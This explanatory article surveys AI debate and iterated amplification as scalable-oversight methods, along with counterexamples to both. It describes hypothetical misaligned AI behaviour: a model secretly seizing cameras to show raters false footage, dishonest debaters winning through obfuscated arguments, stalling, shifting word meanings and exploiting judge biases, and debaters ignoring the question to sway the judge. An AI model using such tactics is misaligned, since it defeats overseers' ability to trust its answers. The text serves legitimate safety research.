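# Counterexamples to AI Debate and Iterated Amplification, Including Obfuscated Arguments

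## Debate, iterated amplification and what counts as a counterexample

Debate and iterated amplification are methods for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Supervising AI systems on such questions is called scalable oversight. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both methods in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, whose verdict sets their rewards. In iterated amplification, a model learns to match the answers of a person who splits a hard question into smaller ones and has copies of the model answer them.

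Both methods also have counterexamples, which here means described cases where the behaviour that scores best under a scheme is not the behaviour its designers wanted. The hardest to resolve are obfuscated arguments, which support a false answer and contain a flaw that neither debater can locate.

### The supervision problem

Every trained model learns from a training signal, which is a reward or a target to match. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge how well a car drives. Neither source is enough for designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, because one person cannot do the job or take in enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. A model trained on the eventual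 results would learn very slowly, because they can take years to arrive.

Developers often settle for a measurable substitute for real benefit, such as how satisfied users say they are. The two usually go together, but under heavy training a model can earn high ratings without benefiting users, by keeping up false appearances or manipulating its raters. In *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist has an incentive to be lazy, and nobody would notice the mistakes.

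The worrying case is a system whose confident answers stand up to human scrutiny although the system knows they are wrong. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give this as an example of misalignment in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Barnes and Christiano state the corresponding goal in *Debate update* (2020). If a model can efficiently find the correct answer to a problem, the training method should favour that answer and need only a manageable number of human judgements to do so.

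Debate is motivated by the question of what help a judge would need. For some tasks, people can show the model what to do. For harder tasks, they can only recognise a good result. For still harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to spot, so a second system could point it out. But that criticism may itself be mistaken, and someone has to point that out too. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) extends this process by having two systems keep criticising each other until a person can decide.

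### Debate: from a large code change to one fact

In a debate, two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. The debaters can be copies of one model playing against itself, as in the training of Go programs. After training, users can take the answer without running the debate.

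*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how debate would work for a model that writes software. Alice submits a large, complex change to a program, and Bob reviews it. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function on that input, step by step, to show that the value is right. Bob disputes one step, a call to a library function, claiming that the library does not behave as Alice supposes. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can now look up the version number without having to read the code change.

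The exchange stays short because it follows only one path through the huge tree of possible objections and replies to a verdict on the code. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from that path only because each side picks the moves that hurt the other most. This structure also explains why a debater who abandons one line of argument for another loses, and why a single exposed flaw is enough to defeat an answer, though such a rule would seem harsh between people.

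Whether debate works then depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that its truth in any given setting is an empirical matter. In their small test, an image classifier that saw six randomly chosen pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar committed to rival labels and took turns revealing the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, so it had much less freedom than a liar debating in English.

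### Iterated amplification and HCH

Amplification has no opponent. It has a person, a model, and a loop in which the person gets better answers by using the model and the model learns from those answers. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with the choice between two designs for a public transit system:

1. The person receives the question and breaks off a smaller one, such as which design costs more, which serves its passengers better, or what could go wrong with each.
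2. Copies of the current model answer these sub-questions.
3. The person combines the answers into a verdict. This takes value judgements as well as facts, for instance about how much risk is acceptable.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it gives the same verdict directly when it meets the original question.
5. The person starts again with the improved model, and can now hand it harder sub-questions.

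At first the model answers at random, so the person is in effect working alone, and the model learns to answer only easy questions. The person can then use the model's answers to handle slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer in turn. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines the answers.

The scheme needs one assumption, that a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, since even ten copies that together do 10% better than one give the model something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five computational puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The model learned them almost as quickly as with ordinary training on correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, whereas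 ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. However, a fixed program split up the puzzles, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems. The argument that they can relies on an analogy with human organisations, which often outperform the individuals in them.

If the loop ran forever and training were perfect, the model would, on the usual account, become HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that same person would with access to the machine. The person is in effect consulting a copy of herself, who consults further copies, without end. Nobody could run this unlimited tree of people, but amplification approaches it one layer at a time, as Elizabeth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). One model imitates a person doing small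 tasks, the next imitates a person who can delegate to that model, and each round adds a level to the tree. If every person asks ten sub-questions, the sixth level down already holds a million people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gives the plainest version, which is to repeatedly train a model to imitate a human who has access to that model.

HCH helps critics separate two doubts. Training may fail to produce a model that matches HCH, which is an engineering problem, or HCH may be the wrong target. If the unlimited tree of people would answer a question badly, a perfectly trained model will too.

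Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification, and the two methods have much in common. The main difference is who chooses the next question. In amplification, a person has to think of a sub-question that would expose a bad answer. In debate, an opponent with the same abilities as the speaker looks for the weak point, which helps when there are too many possible sub-questions for a person to know where to begin.

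### What debate can settle in theory

Researchers study the limits of a scheme by replacing the human judge with a limited algorithm and asking which problems the debaters can settle in front of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses complexity theory this way to work out when an oversight scheme has good equilibria and when it provably cannot work. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching strategy alone.

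In the table below, "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which is the usual stand-in for "feasible". "Exponential" means growing like 2 to the power of that length, or to the power of a polynomial in that length. Each class in the table contains the ones above it. The last column pairs the classes with forms of supervision, following Irving and colleagues and Barnes and Christiano.

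| Class | Yes-or-no questions in the class | Supervision it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm can answer them in polynomial time | The person knows the answer and the model imitates it |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | The model finds the answer and the person checks it |
| MA | As NP, but the checker may use chance and has a bounded probability of error | Debate when the honest debater has only polynomial time |
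| PSPACE | An algorithm can answer them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Debate between debaters with unlimited computation |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof of up to exponential length, checkable in exponential time | The same, plus cross-examination: questioning a saved copy of a debater |

The essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the step from P to NP with research on caffeine and student learning. If a researcher gives a model a fixed plan for reviewing the studies and asks it to carry out the plan, the task is P-type, though some steps call for human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. If the researcher asks only whether caffeine helps students learn, the task is NP-type, because the model has to come up with the plan and justify it, and people need only check the result.

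The best-known theorem about debate puts it at PSPACE. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in that class one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play, over a polynomial number of turns, gives the right answer. The argument is short. Let H be the judge and q the question. If Alice makes one statement x and H checks it, she wins when some x satisfies H, written ∃x H(q, x), and that is NP. Give Bob a reply y. Now Alice needs an x that survives every reply: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Further turns add further pairs of "there is" and "for all":

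∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Every PSPACE problem can be written in this form with a polynomial number of alternations, which is a standard textbook result. If the formula is true, Alice has a good move at every turn whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob has one whatever Alice does. The judge runs H once, on the sequence of statements the debaters produced, and never evaluates the formula itself.

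Counting primes shows how debate can help a judge. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰¹ numbers. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this for about a thousand rounds, until a single number remains and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice's original total was false, she ends up defending a false claim about that number, but if it was true, she can give true counts throughout, whichever halves Bob picks.

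The debaters have much more work to do than the judge. Alice has to know the exact count, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. Bob has to know which half contains the error in every round. The theorem assumes they can do this because they have unlimited computation. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this assumption and called their complexity results only analogies. In 2026 Irving and his co-authors on the prover-estimator paper described the assumption as too strong. With ordinary resources, Bob might know that Alice's total is wrong but have no idea which half to attack, and a debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument.

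Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of anything in PSPACE, which raises the question of why debate needs two debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that Shamir's result requires a computation the checker can write down as mathematics, whereas human judgement is a black box that the checker can query but not inspect. Unlike the debate theorem, the single-prover theorem no longer holds when the computation consults a black box. For example, if an answer depends on every one of many human judgements being right, a lone checker would have to repeat them all. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem when the answer would stay the same even if a small share of the judgements were wrong. In their view, debate also has drawbacks, because it assumes that the two models have equal abilities, that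 training gives them the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful.

Debate can require little of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the question and transcript the judge must read. If a logic circuit of about a million gates computes the answer, Alice can write out the value of every gate and Bob can name one that he says is wrong. The judge then reads 23 bits, made up of Bob's 20-bit pointer and three one-bit values. More generally, for everything that efficient debate can decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The debaters in this model are again all-powerful.

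Two guarantees, completeness and soundness, recur throughout this literature. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines them for a yes-or-no question using two numbers, c above one half and s below it. Completeness means that when the true answer is yes, an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that when the true answer is no, an honest Bob keeps the probability of a "yes" verdict to at most s, whatever Alice does. Without completeness, true answers lose, so training drives the model away from them, and without soundness, training rewards false answers.

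### The method of counterexamples

Much of the criticism of both schemes came from the people who proposed them. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes alternating between thinking of a training method and thinking of a plausible story in which it produces a model that deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to rule the method out. He uses this standard because nobody can say in detail what future neural networks will learn, but it is often easy to describe one way a method could go wrong. He put the chance of finding a method with no such story at 25–50%.

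The critic starts by assuming that the model does whatever the training signal rewards most. Models that do not try to maximise the signal, such as colluding debaters, are a separate worry. The critic then states the question, what the model knows, which behaviour would score best, and why that behaviour is bad. In Christiano's simplest case, a model proposes plans and people rate videos of the predicted results. The model understands the world better than the raters do, and it knows of a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and feeds them false footage that looks better than any real outcome could. This plan gets the highest rating, and the raters never learn what really happened.

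The same test has a formal version for debate. The prover-estimator paper counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads to correct answers on almost all questions. A single equilibrium that leads to wrong answers too often is therefore a counterexample, even if every other equilibrium meets the standard.

A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that the method depends on how far-fetched a failure story may be, because a loose standard turns it into ordinary paranoia and a strict one limits it to testing the typical case. Christiano replied that plausibility is a matter of degree and that nobody needs to draw a firm line. Another reader asked when a story is convincing enough to send him back to designing methods, and he answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it is not. He does reject some stories, such as one in which a model predicted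 the world by simulating it atom by atom, including the computer that ran the simulation, which is impossible. He then repaired the story with a coarser simulation, and the difficulty came back. Other readers object that real networks will never be as neat as those in his examples. He replies that a method which fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complicated reasoning. That seems a fair reason to fix the simple case first, but it does not show that the failure would occur in practice.

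Barnes and her colleagues at OpenAI ran debates with people as the debaters. They looked for a failure, described it as precisely as they could, changed the rules and started again. Their ideal negative result would be a clearly defined problem showing that debate cannot work for some class of questions. They would also accept a single question with a dishonest strategy that reliably wins.

A proposer can reply to a counterexample in four ways, and a case from the 2018 debate paper illustrates all of them. The case is a question about the typical outcome of a long simulation with chance events at every step, such as the course of an epidemic. Alice knows what usually happens, but she can argue for a different outcome by choosing the chance events herself, so that every step looks plausible while the end result is extremely improbable. The halving procedure from the prime-counting example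 narrows the debate to one step, which the judge accepts, so Alice wins with an answer she knows is misleading.

The proposer can change the rules, for example by fixing all the random numbers in advance as part of the question. This removes the randomness, so the theorem applies again. Irving and colleagues doubted that real models could learn to play such a game, especially for chaotic systems.

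They also replied by narrowing the claim, stating that the halving procedure works only for simulations without randomness.

Or the proposer can add an assumption, for example that in every rigged run some quantity changes implausibly, which an honest Bob could point out. Irving and colleagues thought this assumption would hold in some cases but not in general, and left the problem open.

The last reply is that the case is rare, because few important questions depend on a rigged run of this kind. Settling whether that is true requires experiments with trained models. Whatever the experiments show, the reply does not meet Christiano's standard, because he wants a method that works however the facts about neural networks turn out. People who ask only that training usually go well can accept the reply if the evidence supports it.

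## Counterexamples that depend on the judge

The PSPACE theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation and that the judge only has to make a short check, which never goes wrong. Human judges run out of patience, care about things besides the question, and have blind spots. Any of these can let a wrong or useless answer win. More capable debaters do not solve the problem, because they are also better at exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

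### When the facts outnumber the turns

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a toy debate where the debaters can only reveal facts. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on these features, and is either 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no question. Both debaters know every feature. They state their answers simultaneously, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The debater who starts is chosen at random. A debater would gain nothing by lying about a feature, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge can check one feature.

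The judge is ideal apart from her limited patience. She knows how likely each possible world is, updates her beliefs correctly, and ends with an estimate b, her average over the worlds that remain possible. If the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, the first debater's reward is |b − a₂| − |b − a₁| and the second's is the negative of that. Each debater therefore does best when b is close to its own answer and far from its opponent's.

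Suppose the question is whether features 1, 2 and 3 all equal exactly 1, and they do. The judge considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely for each feature, so she initially estimates the probability that all three equal 1 as 0. If each debater has three turns, the honest debater reveals all three features, the estimate rises to 1, and the true answer wins whatever the opponent does. If each has two turns, the honest debater can reveal only two of them, and the opponent, who answered 0, reveals features that are irrelevant to the question. The judge still gives the third feature no chance of being exactly 1, so her estimate stays at 0 and the false answer wins by the largest possible margin, even though four turns would have been enough to reveal all three features.

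In this model, the truth always wins if the answer depends on no more features than one debater has turns. With one more feature, the error can be as high as 1, as in the example, and for some questions it averages 1/2. One such question is whether the number of features equal to 1 is odd or even (its parity), when each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The judge's estimate stays at 1/2 until the debaters have revealed every relevant feature, so both debaters do best by answering 1/2, although the true answer is always 0 or 1.

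The parity question goes even worse if the judge expects nearly every feature to be 0 and they all turn out to be 1. After each turn she is confident that no more 1s are coming, so her estimate swings between almost 0 and almost 1, and the last speaker decides where it stops. Kovařík and Carey show that the error is at least half the gap between the estimates that the two speaking orders produce. If swapping the order changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth.

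A dishonest debater can also stall. Suppose the answer drops to 0 if one unlikely feature equals 1, unless a second, equally unlikely feature also equals 1. If both equal 1, the dishonest debater can reveal the first, and the judge's estimate falls to 0. The honest debater must then use a turn to reveal the second. If correcting the estimate requires revealing k features instead of one, a single objection uses up k of the honest debater's turns.

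Debate does better when the facts are independent evidence, like questionnaire replies from people who have not spoken to each other. Each fact then shifts the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no") by a fixed amount, and the shifts add up. Each debater presents their N strongest facts, and the speaking order no longer matters. The remaining error, in log-odds, is the net shift from the facts that neither side had time to present.

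It also does better when a few features largely determine the answer. Suppose the answer varies by at most L across all worlds, and the i-th feature accounts for at most L/2ⁱ of that variation. Then with N turns each, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, even if a turn reveals only one binary digit of a feature. For L = 1 and N = 100, this bound is about 0.001.

The model leaves out much of what makes debate powerful. In the prime-counting example, Alice could commit to a total for half the range, and Bob could attack it without listing the primes. Kovařík and Carey consider such high-level claims critical to debate's success, so their limit on the number of features does not apply to debate in general. Stalling and the fight for the last word are harder to dismiss because they also occur in ordinary arguments. The model also makes the favorable assumption that the judge has accurate beliefs about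 how likely each world is, and its worst cases might become normal if the judge were biased.

### How to score a rebuttal

In a debate in ordinary language, the judge must decide whether to believe statements that nobody has answered. If she believes all of them, the last speaker wins. If she believes only what she can verify, debaters have no reason to break their claims down. Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The honest debater can support its total by stating the totals of the two halves, but the judge can't check those either, so the extra claims only give the opponent more to attack.

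One remedy is for the judge to assume that a debater could have used the remaining turns to defend any unchallenged statement. If no turns remain, she gives such statements no weight. It is an open question how much she can infer from a statement that would survive a debate of a given length.

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), Abram Demski proposed changing the rewards in debate. He assumes that every bad argument and every bad rebuttal has a rebuttal that would convince a person. The judge scores each turn as it comes, assuming nobody will rebut it. A debater who makes an apparently decisive rebuttal gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0. The debate may end at random after any turn.

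In Demski's example, a person finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person might have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The judge finds this decisive, so the second system gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This convinces the judge too, and the second system concedes, leaving both on −1.

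With a penalty of 2, conceding is better than bluffing. Suppose a debater with no honest reply invents a dishonest one that convinces the judge. The debater immediately gains 1 point. The debate then ends with probability p, and otherwise the opponent exposes the bluff. If the penalty for exposure were 1 point, the bluff would gain 1 − (1 − p) = p points on average, which is always positive. With a penalty of 2 points, the average is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative as long as p is below one half.

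This scoring is no longer zero-sum, and Kovařík had argued that debate needs zero-sum rewards. In his example, which Demski quotes, a debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal, but the flaw is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but not if both sides lose when the judge is confused.

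Demski acknowledged a similar danger in his own game. A debater who expects dishonest replies does best to resign early, before it loses 2 points several times. He roughly estimated that exposing a lie is worthwhile only if the rebuttal is more than twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest answer to it.

Rohin Shah argued in the comments that if a convincing dishonest reply is always available, the first debater can open with a lie and the second will concede, because an honest rebuttal would lower its score overall. Under zero-sum scoring, the second debater would at least object. Shah added that in that case no rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium, since nothing in the game would distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. In the more hopeful case, honest arguments soon reach a point where no convincing dishonest reply exists, and ordinary zero-sum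 scoring already rewards honesty.

Demski later added a note to the essay conceding that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring. He kept a weaker hope that, even if convincing lies always exist, they are harder to find during training than honest rebuttals. Shah's argument is stronger, because a scoring rule can change how often debaters risk lying but can't help a judge who finds lies and honest rebuttals equally convincing.

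### The question-ignoring argument

Even a judge who can recognise the right answer may not reward it. Joe Collman argues this in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* (2021). In his example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" and Alice says 4. Bob instead describes a practical step that would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and argues convincingly that rewarding him would do more good than rewarding Alice. The judge has instructions to pick the better answer to the question, but she picks Bob because she cares about consequences.

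The judge already has Bob's information, whichever way she rules. She would reward him because her verdict trains the debaters and she wants more information of this kind in future. Bob can win without lying if he knows something far more valuable than the answer, and an extremely capable debater always will. The most valuable thing he could say will rarely have anything to do with the question. He could say "4" and then add his information, but if answers have a maximum length, the "4" takes up space he could use for something more valuable.

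Collman was more than 99% confident that this is an issue for optimal play with human judges who care about consequences. He was 70% sure that he had not missed an easy fix and that developers can't safely ignore the problem. He expected real systems to develop this behavior gradually, first clarifying the question, then extending it, and finally ignoring it. He thought this could begin soon after a system becomes better than its users at choosing what to ask next.

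Collman accepts that a system that volunteered valuable information would still be useful. But its developers would have less control over it. They could no longer steer training by choosing the questions, or stay safe by asking only questions on which they trust the judge. A debater who can talk about anything also has more ways to exploit a judge's biases, such as a tendency to favor plans to save the world. Holland, Zhu and Xue found in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that debaters can choose among true arguments to serve other ends even when the verdict is correct.

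One of several fixes Collman tested was to discard the answer whenever a human judges the debate, and show users only answers from debates judged by a model that predicts human verdicts. Bob's information then has no direct benefit, but he still wins because the judge can reward him to encourage similar answers later.

Another fix is to find a judge who follows rules whatever the consequences, whom Collman calls "Kant 2.0". A capable debater might argue this judge out of his principles. Even if no debater could, Collman doubts that people would want a system based on such inflexible values, for instance when the correct answer contains dangerous information. He also considers adding a third AI system to argue for following the rules. If this system had a reliably persuasive argument, Bob would foresee it and answer the question. Bob therefore ignores the question only when he expects the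 third system to fail, though it might still sometimes succeed.

Restricting debaters to yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers works better. A judge could in principle still choose the wrong option for its consequences, but Collman thinks the restriction removes the problem in practice. The restriction suits only questions whose possible answers are known in advance, and answering an open question through a series of yes-or-no questions may be too slow. It can also be unsafe, because sometimes the only safe answer is that the question rests on a misunderstanding.

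He also expects less trouble when each judge sees only one small step of a debate. Such a judge might read the conclusion that she should break the rules without seeing the argument for it, and she would probably keep following her instructions.

One commenter objected that the judge can mark "4" as correct and still use what Bob told her. The commenter argued that if rewarding non-answers is bad for training, a rational judge would know this and refuse, so the failure only happens if Bob has manipulated her. Collman replied that ignoring the question is sometimes the right choice, which makes the wrong cases harder to spot. Developers who see a non-answer win can't tell whether the judge had a good reason or was tricked.

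A reader did not see why usefulness should affect the verdict, so Collman imagined a debate in a burning building about when to have lunch. Alice says that there is a fire, and Bob says that one o'clock would be best. Hardly any judge would reward Bob. The reader pointed out that the argument relies on the judge believing that training is still going on. Collman agreed that debaters would probably start answering the question again once they knew training had ended, if they had no other persuasive reason to ignore it.

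A third commenter expected the best debaters to break the judge's mind instead of informing her. Collman said his argument holds even if the judge only comes to believe true things.

The burning building example shows that a sensible judge can have good reason to ignore a question, but she can confirm that emergency for herself. In the arithmetic example, she has to weigh Bob's information against the value of a system that reliably answers what people ask. Collman thinks she would put reliability first only when the information is not much more valuable than a direct answer. His counterexample is therefore strongest when questions are open-ended and the debaters know far more than the judge, and much weaker when the system chooses from a list of options.

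### Systematic human error

A judge may also follow her instructions and still be wrong about a whole class of claims. Charlie Steiner raised this problem in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). The post introduces a protocol in which Alice splits a claim into parts and Bob estimates how probable each part is. Steiner imagined people who always rate positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding claims as improbable. They might accept that a bridge will hold but doubt that it has no dangerous cracks.

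Alice chooses the sub-claims, so she can pick ones on which the judge's opinions contradict each other. If Bob repeats the judge's own probabilities, Alice can show that they are inconsistent. If he makes them consistent, he has to disagree with the judge somewhere. Steiner thought Bob would lose either way.

Geoffrey Irving, replying to Steiner, did not claim that the protocol solves this. He suggested thinking of debate as a fast way to evaluate a very large computation. The slow way would be to follow every branch of the argument and have people answer every question in it. The remaining questions are whether the full computation is safe, even with small changes, and whether training for debate produces one of those safe versions. The doubts about HCH fall under the same two questions. Systematic bias can make the full computation unsafe, in which case even a perfect debate protocol would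 reach the same wrong answer, only faster.

Irving's example was AI safety research. Many organisations plan to use scalable oversight to automate it, and people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving co-wrote, argues that alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training pressure makes this worse, because the mistakes that remain are mostly those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

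Irving (2025) had published a partial defence, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a month before Steiner's comment. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate depends on a human answer to a marked question, Bob may replace that answer with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive any errors of that size. An argument that depends on a single human judgement will fail, because Bob can mark that question and reverse the answer.

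Bob's rule covers too many questions to write down, so Irving borrowed an idea from cross-examination. The protocol saves a copy of Bob, named Cliff, at the start. It asks Cliff whether to reject each question, resetting him every time. A random sample of questions shows whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving was unsure whether the approach would work for debaters with limited computation.

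The fraction ε also depends on which questions one counts. A judge who is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong about nearly all the questions that skilled debaters steer towards. Developers can avoid this mismatch by watching trained debaters to find out which questions debates reach, then measuring errors on those. They would still have to assume that people are reliable on these questions, however strange the questions are.

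Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's interference. He compared the human judge to an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can mark them all and stay within his limit. Alice can then use only what she can prove without the oracle. The same could happen to any true claim whose evidence comes from a narrow subject.

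Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known correct answers. Irving replied that for some questions, larger teams with more expertise and time can give better answers to compare against. For the others, he suggested that developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He admitted that this second method sets ε by what keeps the system competitive, not by what is safe.

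Roger Dearnaley thought a single error rate was too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and those may be fairly random, but a manipulator can produce errors in a chosen direction. Steiner's case is difficult for the same reason. A judge who distrusts every negative-sounding claim is wrong about a large, predictable share of questions, well beyond any small ε, so Irving's protocol offers no guarantee with such a judge.

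## Debates between people on physics problems and the rules they changed

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano led OpenAI's debates between people in 2019 and 2020. Debaters who knew the subject well stood in for highly capable AI systems, and judges stood in for the people who would supervise them. Barnes and colleagues reasoned that if no rules could get human experts to answer honestly, it would probably also be difficult to train a model with superhuman expertise to do so.

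### Questions, debaters and judges

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. In one, the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team had also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full and the judge could see only in short quotations. They settled on physics because it makes the judge deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts. They avoided problems that needed much formal mathematics, where they were already fairly confident that debate would work.

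Good questions were ones that attentive judges often got wrong but debaters could reliably answer correctly and explain. A question about slinkies was unsuitable because videos clearly show what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation for it. Other questions had a second reasonable answer, which the team noticed only while preparing the dishonest case. The team later added a "question-definer", who knew no more physics than a judge and ruled on what a question meant without seeing the debate or the answer.

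In the first design, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk read the transcripts and judged them. The team planned to compare these workers with judges who had seen no arguments and with judges who had read a single explanation, right or wrong. The workers tended to rush, but debates still failed with very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The team then stopped looking for small improvements over a baseline and set a harder target, that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

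Workers from Positly, another recruitment service, also gave poor verdicts, partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano introduced a screening test, which judges passed only if they answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition was meant to exclude judges who could solve the much harder debate problems alone, because they would reach the right verdict under any rules.

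By August 2020, Barnes was offering $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. She was also looking for opponents who were good at physics and deception and believed a dishonest strategy could win. Judges now had five minutes to decide the final round.

### Keeping the debate on the flaw

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice's density varied. The opponent pretended not to understand the question and asked a different one. After a few such exchanges, judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

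Barnes told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that a more careful reader would not solve this. When two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a layperson cannot know which supposed mistake to look into. The debaters do know, so the rules have to use their knowledge.

The team therefore divided debates into rounds. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims, and the whole argument must fit in 250 characters. Each then objects to the other's claims, or to how they fit together, and the other side either concedes an objection or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The debate continues until no challenged objections are left or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. The judge decides only the final round, which should be about something very narrow, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

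Under the new rules, both debaters write at the same time, and each has to explain their own answer as well as criticise the other's. This removes another advantage that dishonest debaters had. Previously, a dishonest debater could split a problem up in the wrong way and then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The honest debater was left attacking this framework and never got to present a better one.

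The rounds made it easier to deceive with true claims that together suggested something false, because the honest debater had no false claim to take into the next round. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round, asking which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can take this question into the next round and explain there why the implication is misleading.

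Deciding whether a claim is true also caused problems. For example, "The king of France is bald" is hard to classify as true or false because France has no king. The team changed the task so that the debaters give rival answers to a question and the judge picks the better one. An answer of "probably" can then beat a confident answer if the honest debater shows that the confidence is unjustified.

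However, a judge may take "better" to mean better for the world, which lets debaters use the question-ignoring argument. Barnes recalled a team in American competitive debating that made roughly this argument, saying that a verdict in its favour would make debating more fun and so benefit students. She doubted that banning such appeals would be wise, since a ban would also make it hard to debate what someone ought to do.

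### Shifting meanings and cross-examination

Short claims are easy to misinterpret on purpose. Suppose a dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The true total is four. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, both counts are right but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong. The debater can use the first meaning when the opponent attacks the count and the second when the opponent attacks the addition.

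The same thing happened in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, floating in a full tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the air no longer displaces any, so the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but it does not displace more. The judge sees only one half of the argument at a time, and each half is true under one of the two meanings. A rule against vague language would not help, because honest debaters limited to 250 characters are vague too.

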